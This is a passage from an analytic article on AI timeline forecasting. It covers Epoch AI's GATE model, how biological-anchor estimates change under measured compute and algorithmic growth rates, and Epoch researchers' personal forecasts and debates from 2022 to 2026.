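Epoch released its own model of this kind, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. Its paper, *GATE* (2025), takes its compute requirement directly from biological anchors. By default, AI that can automate essentially every task in the economy requires 10^36.5 effective FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41 based on Cotra's distribution.

That default is about 100 times the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. It may also omit five years of algorithmic progress, which would make it too high. Cotra stated her requirement for 2020 algorithms, but GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, and the paper's explanation of the figure does not mention an adjustment. If algorithms improve threefold a year, adjusting would lower the figure about 240-fold.

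GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated. The share begins to rise when the largest training run reaches a threshold, then increases in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. With the default inputs, the threshold is about 10^30.5 FLOP and full automation takes six orders of magnitude more, so each tenfold increase automates another 15% of tasks. Developers can also automate harder tasks by using more compute when they run a model. By default, they need two orders of magnitude more compute at that stage for each order of magnitude they save in training.

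Compute not used to train new systems runs "digital workers", which add to economic output. Part of that output pays for more chips, factories and research. A simulated planner chooses how much to invest to maximise people's consumption over time. Because the planner can foresee the returns, it invests long before automation has produced much. Expanding chip production quickly is expensive, which slows the process.

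According to AI Futures Project, AGI arrives in 2034 with GATE's median inputs, but Epoch AI does not offer this as its forecast. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI says that the outputs depend on the assumptions and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general dynamics. In its launch post for *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI reports that the simulated economy consistently accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. It also describes an unrealistic result, in which the planner, with the default inputs, immediately spends 20% of world output on AI, nearly $20 trillion a year.

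### Re-running the models with measured growth

John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch's figures in 2025 and got full economic automation around 2030. In February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, used this work to explain why biological anchors had given such late dates. He concluded that Cotra got most of the difficult parts right and that her error came mainly from one input. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and algorithms to improve 1.3-fold, but the actual rates were about 10.7-fold and 3-fold.

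Crox's own comparison is 12-fold against 2.5-fold. His 12-fold combines Epoch's direct measurement of training compute, which grew four- to fivefold a year, with threefold algorithmic progress. Alexander's 10.7-fold has the same algorithmic rate but puts the growth of physical compute at 3.6-fold, the product of higher spending, cheaper compute and longer training runs. (That 3.6 is the same number as the assumed growth of effective compute, but only by coincidence.)

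The assumed growth rates differ more. Crox's rate of 2.5-fold a year comes from the starting settings of Davidson's interactive model, in which physical compute grows about 1.9-fold a year. Alexander's rate of 3.6-fold a year probably applies to the years before 2025, when Cotra expected spending to rise steeply to $1 billion. After that, her assumptions imply growth of only about 2.4-fold a year.

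This affects how much of the error is due to algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, the rate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between Alexander's two figures, but only about half of the gap between Crox's. The rest of Crox's gap comes from physical compute, which also grew faster than in Davidson's settings.

A simple calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. The largest training run in 2020, for GPT-3, took about 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴, so effective compute has to grow 3 × 10¹¹-fold. The time this takes is

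log(3 × 10¹¹) / log(3.6) ≈ 21 years, or log(3 × 10¹¹) / log(10.7) ≈ 11 years

The first gives 2041 and the second 2031. The same calculation for the other horizons, using Cotra's medians, gives:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Short horizon (10³¹) | Medium horizon (3 × 10³⁴) | Long horizon (10³⁸) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 21 years | 30 years | 39 years |
| 3.6-fold | 14 years | 21 years | 27 years |
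| 10.7-fold | 8 years | 11 years | 15 years |

The 2.4-fold rate gives a date of 2050 for the medium horizon, close to Cotra's published median. Faster growth makes the choice of horizon less important. The dates for the short and long horizons are 18 years apart at 2.4-fold growth, but only 7 years apart at 10.7-fold growth.

The calculation leaves out Cotra's ceilings on spending and algorithmic progress, and the spread of probability around each anchor. It also ignores AI's help with research, which would bring the dates forward, and the time needed to deploy a system. It assumes growth continues at the same rate. At that rate, the largest run would use more than 10²⁹ FLOP of physical compute by 2031, about the level at which Crox expected energy supply to become a constraint. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph suggesting that the time needed to move data between chips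 could severely limit training between 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP.

Crox's result of 2030 depends on a lower compute requirement as well as on Epoch's growth rates, although Alexander presents it as the result of growth rates alone. With Epoch's rates and Davidson's original requirement, the model gave late 2034. Crox then lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He estimated that AI systems from late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and worked out from this how much further they had to go. Lowering the requirement alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. His headline date of 2030 is the average across faster and slower scenarios.

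The measured trends account for about half of the revision. The other half depends on a figure that Crox admitted was hard to ground in data. He considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

### How fast is algorithmic progress?

Cotra took her algorithmic rate mainly from one study of image classification. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained six systems from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The compute required fell by half about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain a year. Cotra assumed slower progress because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative task that no system can yet do. Astral Codex Ten quotes her note that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her adjustment explains about a third of the difference between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and the study's lower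 rate explains the rest.

Epoch's researchers found faster progress. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated a halving time of 9 months from a statistical analysis of published results on the same image benchmark. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated 8 months for language models, which is where the threefold figure comes from. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three other estimates, with halving times between 6 and 8 months.

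Newer estimates are mostly higher, and very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also by Ho and colleagues, puts models on a common scale of capability and measures how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a similar method. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho reviewed the evidence and gave his own best guess of 10-fold a year, including improvements made after a model's initial training.

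| Estimate | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval, updated data) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

Small datasets are one reason for the wide ranges. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. Extending that fivefold monthly gain over a year would imply an efficiency gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times. Statistical models avoid such implausible results but need stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, true growth could be as much as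 nine times slower than the paper estimated.

These estimates may also not measure what a timeline model needs. Much of the gain may come from better data, including text written by larger models. In an early example, DistilBERT learned from the language model BERT and kept 97% of its abilities with 3% of its training compute. Learning from an existing model makes it possible to reproduce an ability with much less compute, but does less to help developers build something more capable than any existing model, which TAI requires.

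The gains also depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the total gain from LSTMs to modern transformers exceeded 20,000-fold, and most of it came from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data. The extrapolation covers at least five orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is doubtful. But if the pattern holds, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of new ideas comes from a few old ones whose benefit grows with compute.

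The timeline models multiply algorithmic progress by physical compute as if the two were independent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this standard approach misspecified because algorithmic progress depends on compute. A shortage of chips, money or power would therefore slow algorithmic progress as well as hardware growth, and effective compute would fall further below the 10.7-fold trend than the hardware shortfall alone would imply. This dependence could also weaken Davidson's feedback loop, since automated researchers might need ever larger training runs to benefit from their discoveries.

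Other recent figures are close to Alexander's. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies 1.5-fold better hardware, 2.5-fold more investment and threefold better algorithms to get about 11-fold a year, and rounds down to 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives fivefold growth in training compute and a two- to sixfold gain from algorithms, which together imply 10- to 30-fold growth. Both rely on Epoch's data, so they are not independent confirmation.

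Starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020, effective compute would reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2027 if physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improved at Ho's best-guess rate. His full range gives dates from 2025 to 2033. These dates assume that his current estimate also holds for the early 2020s, but Ho suspects that progress has sped up since then.

### Are the anchors right?

Correcting the growth rate does not test whether the compute requirement is correct. At 10.7-fold annual growth, a requirement 1,000 times too high delays the predicted date by only about three years, so quite different requirements can give dates around 2030. Alexander regards the corrected forecast as a success partly because it fits current expectations, but many people hold those expectations because they have watched the same trends.

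AI Futures Project now prefers to base the requirement on benchmarks instead of the brain. Its model extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This approach uses evidence about actual systems, but someone still has to judge how long the tasks must be before AI can replace a company's programmers.

It is becoming possible to test the anchors themselves. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since 2020, it passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2025 without producing TAI. At that rate, it would reach the short-horizon anchor in about 2028.

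## 2022 to 2026: the dates Epoch's researchers gave in their own names

Epoch has no organisation-wide timeline. Its staff weighted other people's forecasts in 2023, and Barnett mentioned in a 2025 podcast that they have also held internal forecasting exercises. The dates they have published are personal and refer to different milestones, including AGI, faster economic growth and the automation of one researcher's tasks.

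| Date | Person | At Epoch then? | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Marius Hobbhahn | Yes | TAI | Median 2041 |
| November 2023 | Ege Erdil | Yes | AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs | Median 40 years away |
| December 2023 | Marius Hobbhahn | No | AGI | Median 2030 or earlier |
| October 2024 | Jaime Sevilla | Yes | AI that can work alongside people in the economy | No date given |
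| March 2025 | Ege Erdil | Yes | AI could do any job that could be remote | About 30 years away |
| March 2025 | Ege Erdil | Yes | Economic growth above 5% for a couple of years | About 35 years away |
| March 2025 | Matthew Barnett | Yes | Economic growth above 5% for a couple of years | 10–15 years away |
| March 2025 | Matthew Barnett | Yes | Economic growth of 30% a year | About 20 years away, or slightly more |
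| April 2025 | Ege Erdil | Around his departure | Full automation of remote work | Median about 20 years away |
| September 2025 | Yafah Edelman | Yes | AI does all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people | 2035 (90% interval 2027 to 2045 or 2050) |
| September 2025 | Jaime Sevilla | Yes | AI does all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people | Most likely 2034, median perhaps a decade later |
| February 2026 | Anson Ho | Yes | AI does three of his own work tasks | 50% dates from late 2027 to early 2029 |

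A forecast for one milestone can't be used as a forecast for another. Barnett's median date for AI as good as people at everything, for example, was 10 to 15 years away or less. He was only 70–80% sure that such AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year, so his median date for that growth rate was later.

### Hobbhahn and the debate of 2023

Hobbhahn's forecast changed a lot in a year. By December 2023 he was running Apollo Research, a separate AI safety organisation, and he added his new median to *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. The median applied only to AGI. He was "mostly confused about TAI" because he had conflicting beliefs about how powerful AI would affect the economy. He also gave a substantial probability that AI able to automate most current jobs would arrive before 2026, but it did not. He credited much of his change of mind to Daniel Kokotajlo,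 then a researcher at OpenAI, whose intuitions about timelines had proved better than his own.

*AI Timelines* is a three-hour written debate from November 2023 between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, asked them when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

Erdil gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would think a compute-based model like Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. If so, he expected to agree roughly with Cotra. Otherwise, he saw no clear path to AGI and fell back on the long timescales he would expect for a technology that nobody has a concrete plan to build. He gave a one-in-three chance that AGI would take more than 75 years. His median was therefore three times as far away as Cotra's, even though he gave Cotra's framework even odds.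 If half the probability is spread over a century or more, the overall median falls near the end of the other half.

In Erdil's median scenario, the largest training runs reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP within five to ten years, and then shortages of chips and other supplies slow further growth. After ten years, a leading AI company might earn about $30 billion a year. The systems would be valuable but have strange weaknesses, and they could not replace people in most jobs. He cited GPT-4 as an example, since it could do many impressive things but reportedly could not play noughts and crosses.

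Kokotajlo asked why fixing such weaknesses should take 30 years after 2030, rather than 3 or 300. Erdil answered that his median was based on intuition and expressed the betting odds he would accept. He and Cotra also appealed to Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo thought the law applied to plans with many steps but not to measured trends, since nobody halves the slope of a graph of chip progress to allow for delays.

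The most concrete crux was whether AI could transfer its skills to unfamiliar tasks. Kokotajlo described a hypothetical system that had trained on other kinds of video game and became decent at its first shooting game after an hour's practice. Erdil said that seeing this in 2025 would move him substantially towards Kokotajlo's view. Cotra did not expect such transfer soon either, but she thought developers could do without it by training AI directly on AI research tasks. She gave a 15% chance to Erdil's scenario or a slower one, and 25% to Kokotajlo's or a faster one.

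By early 2025 Erdil had shortened his median from 40 to 30 years because he had underestimated progress in mathematics and, more importantly to him, the revenue of AI companies. He didn't shorten it further, because AI was improving much more slowly at carrying out long plans and adapting to changing circumstances.

### Erdil's case for multi-decade timelines

Erdil (2025) explained his reasoning in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published in Epoch's newsletter on 26 April. He estimated that full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, with about a 30% chance of it within ten years. He noted that many others at Epoch had much shorter timelines. In the podcast Epoch had released a month earlier, he estimated that AI able to do any potentially remote job was 30 years away. The two milestones differ slightly, but Erdil did not explain the ten-year gap.

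Erdil first asked which trend forecasters should extrapolate. People with short timelines often point to the speed of recent progress, but no benchmark measures AI's ability to do all remote work, and it is unclear how impressive AI must become before it can do so. He chose Nvidia's revenue as the most reliable indicator. The company publishes quarterly accounts, and its customers include AI developers and other large technology companies.

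To turn revenue into a date, Erdil estimated how much people earn from work that AI could do remotely. Labour receives about 60% of US GDP, and jobs that people can do from home make up 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The US accounts for about a quarter of the world economy, so the worldwide figure would be about $30 trillion. He lowered this to $20 trillion because most other countries have a smaller share of such jobs.

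If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years. But since early 2023 it had grown linearly, by about $20 billion of annualised revenue each quarter. At that pace, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion. Erdil considered this far too pessimistic and chose a path between the two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. Each doubling then takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before, so the seventh takes more than eight times as long as the first.

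His precedent was the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. After 2000, its revenue doubled at most twice more, adjusted for inflation.

AI could avoid a similar slowdown by speeding up its own development. Many people with short timelines expect a software-only singularity, in which AI takes over AI research and improves its own algorithms ever faster without needing many more chips. Erdil thought this unlikely. A researcher's job involves much more than writing code and interpreting results, so automating it may be little easier than automating remote work in general. Millions of automated researchers would also need real-world data and compute for experiments. He also expected algorithmic progress to slow if compute stopped growing, and later studies supported the view that this progress depends on compute.

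He admitted that these arguments were "not very strong". He still gave about a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He found a broader feedback loop more plausible, in which AI automates much of the economy and the extra output pays for more chips. But that loop can't start until automation is widespread, so it gives no reason to expect widespread automation sooner.

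The rest of Erdil's case concerns the compute needed to run AI workers. It relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy. Evolution has made the human brain efficient at everyday skills but not at arithmetic or chess. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than 10 times faster at the online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. He expected this speed advantage to keep shrinking as AI took on harder jobs.

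He therefore expected AI to need at least as much compute as the brains of the people it replaced. He put one brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which gives about 10²⁵ for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹, or about 1/2,000 of that. If chip prices kept falling at the same rate for 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶ FLOP per second.

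This comparison sets a higher bar than Erdil's premise requires. To automate remote work, AI would have to match only the brains of remote workers, and only during working hours. The $20 trillion threshold has a related weakness, because AI that worked much more cheaply than people could automate all remote work while bringing in far less revenue than remote workers now earn in wages.

Erdil's evidence against cheap AI labour was that the industry earned only about $10,000 a year for every chip equivalent to an Nvidia H100. That was close to world output per person and had not risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had become much more capable.

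One reader of Sharmake's forum copy of the article objected that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies spend on AI, not how much work AI does. Another thought AI compute had grown so fast because chip makers had switched production from other customers to AI companies. This reader expected this rapid growth to end between about 2027 and 2033, and the chance of AGI arriving soon to fall considerably if it had not arrived by then. That would support long timelines for anyone who doubts that the remaining growth is enough to produce AGI.

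### Replies from colleagues

Barnett had already challenged Erdil in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, a podcast Epoch released on 28 March 2025. Barnett thought Erdil had the longest timelines at Epoch and his own were among the shortest. The three-year figure in the title was closer to the views of Kokotajlo and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, than to either speaker's.

Erdil and Barnett both thought AI would transform the economy mainly by doing ordinary work, not by acting as a team of brilliant scientists. Both also accepted Moravec's paradox. Barnett illustrated the paradox with an AI agent that kept getting stuck on web pages, although a chatbot could probably have explained which button to click.

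Barnett's main challenge was that if new evidence had always shortened Erdil's timeline, Erdil should expect it to do so again and might as well adopt Barnett's view now. Erdil replied that he had not revised his forecast often enough to show a bias. Before he studied AI, his median for 30% annual growth might have been 200 years away, while Barnett's had been in the late 21st century. Barnett suggested that they had perhaps responded to the evidence in the same way from different starting points. If so, further evidence should gradually bring their forecasts together, but it would not show who had started from a better estimate.

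Sevilla was less willing to name a date in AXRP's podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024). He thought that training an AI system able to work alongside people would probably take more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and he spread his probability roughly evenly across the orders of magnitude from there to 10³⁶. He expected the largest training run to reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Taken literally, these figures imply about a 30% chance that the largest run will use enough compute by then, though Sevilla did not draw that conclusion and warned against taking such numbers very seriously.

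A year later Sevilla and Edelman did give dates for AI that could perform every cognitive task as cheaply as a person. The published transcript rarely labels its speakers, so who gave which date is inferred from context. Sevilla again expected a training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, roughly 1,000 times the largest at the time. He compared this with the roughly 10,000-fold jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He thought the resulting systems could write all code and solve important scientific problems, but would still struggle with tasks such as keeping track of a long-term strategy. Another hundredfold increase might be enough for those tasks, and he guessed it would take until about 2034.

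This would bring the largest training run to about 10³¹ FLOP. In 2023, Erdil did not expect 10³⁰ FLOP to be enough for AI to replace people at most tasks. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much training compute it takes to overcome AI's remaining weaknesses, which nobody has measured.

The speed of the build-out is also uncertain. A thousandfold increase in five years requires almost fourfold growth a year. Edelman expected growth to slow to between 2.5- and threefold a year once companies stopped lengthening their training runs, which would produce only a 100- to 250-fold increase over five years, although companies could go faster by devoting more of their chips to training. Edelman also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that the first tenfold expansion of AI infrastructure takes one year, the second takes two, and the third takes three. The rule reflected Edelman's belief that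 investors wait for results before spending more. Investors in GATE do not wait, and this was Edelman's biggest disagreement with the model.

Sevilla and Edelman agreed with Erdil that algorithmic progress probably depends on large experiments, so their mid-2030s dates did not rely on a software-only singularity. If experiments turned out to matter little, Edelman expected superintelligence almost as soon as AI could replace AI researchers.

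Both expected AI to spread quickly once it was good enough. Edelman argued that millions of people can learn about a new ChatGPT ability the day after its release. Sevilla thought people would keep checking AI's work and robots would take longer. He still thought the world economy could grow by 10% a year by about 2035, and AI could replace almost all human labour by 2040.

Sevilla first called this the default Epoch model, then withdrew the name because his colleagues might not agree. It described the most likely course of events, not a median forecast. He could think of more things that would delay events than speed them up, so his own median was perhaps ten years later. Edelman's estimates were closer together.

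### The departures of 2025

Besiroglu and Erdil left Epoch in 2025 to launch Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, according to a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with them. Epoch now lists Barnett as a former employee too.

These departures probably shortened the average timeline of Epoch's staff, even if nobody changed their mind. According to Barnett, Erdil had the longest timelines on the staff. Barnett's were near the short end, but he thought that Pablo Villalobos and Anson Ho, who stayed, held similar views to his.

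The interview with Besiroglu and Erdil opens with a section titled "AGI will take another 3 decades", so they did not start their new company in the belief that full automation was close. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts, including both men's, of when AI will do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, but Besiroglu did not. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 made it earlier. FutureSearch cautions that some forecasters used rather different definitions.

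### Ho's forecast for his own job

Ho tried a narrower method in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026). He gave AI systems three tasks from Epoch's work and forecast when they would succeed. He didn't want to rely on benchmarks, which mostly consist of tidy tasks that a computer can mark. AI had already matched human experts on OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of realistic professional tasks, with little visible effect on the economy.

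| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance by end of 2026 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE website | Working site, but wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Copy an article to two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes invented | 10% | Mid-2028 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but Ho would rather start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |

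For the website, Ho could use the measured trend in AI's time horizon. The evaluation group METR estimates this horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was about six hours when Ho wrote, and he expected it to double roughly twice a year, reaching about a day by December. Rebuilding the website would take a person several days.

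Copying the article was tedious but easy for a person and took about two hours. The AI agents did badly because the task required them to use a computer by sight. METR had found that time horizons for such tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter, although they were growing at about the same rate.

Writing had no comparable trend, so Ho relied on judgement. He had given Claude about 40 comments over two rounds, and new errors appeared as it fixed old ones. He expected slower progress partly because good writing is hard to score automatically and AI companies have more to gain from coding. His figures for jobs and typical pay imply that American software engineers earn about nine times as much in total as American writers.

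Ho expected to keep his job once AI could do all three tasks. The tasks he had chosen were not the hardest parts of his work, and he expected to move on to whatever AI still did badly, such as asking good follow-up questions in a podcast interview. He thought AI could do large parts of his current work by the end of the decade, and that his job would last "a handful more years" after that.

### The evidence of 2026

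Progress since these forecasts has been fast. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with the six months Ho had assumed. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, close to his projection of a day, though on a new and harder set of tasks. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The previous record was 169, and the new score was ahead of the earlier trend.

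Erdil considered AI revenue better evidence than achievements in mathematics or coding, and by 2025 it was growing faster than he had expected. In his podcast with Barnett, he said that leading AI companies seemed likely to reach his ten-year revenue figure by 2028 or 2029. This growth counts against his 2023 scenario more than against his 2025 argument, which already allowed for it and depended on a later slowdown. Time horizons and benchmark scores provide little evidence about the everyday competence that he and Ho expected AI to acquire last.
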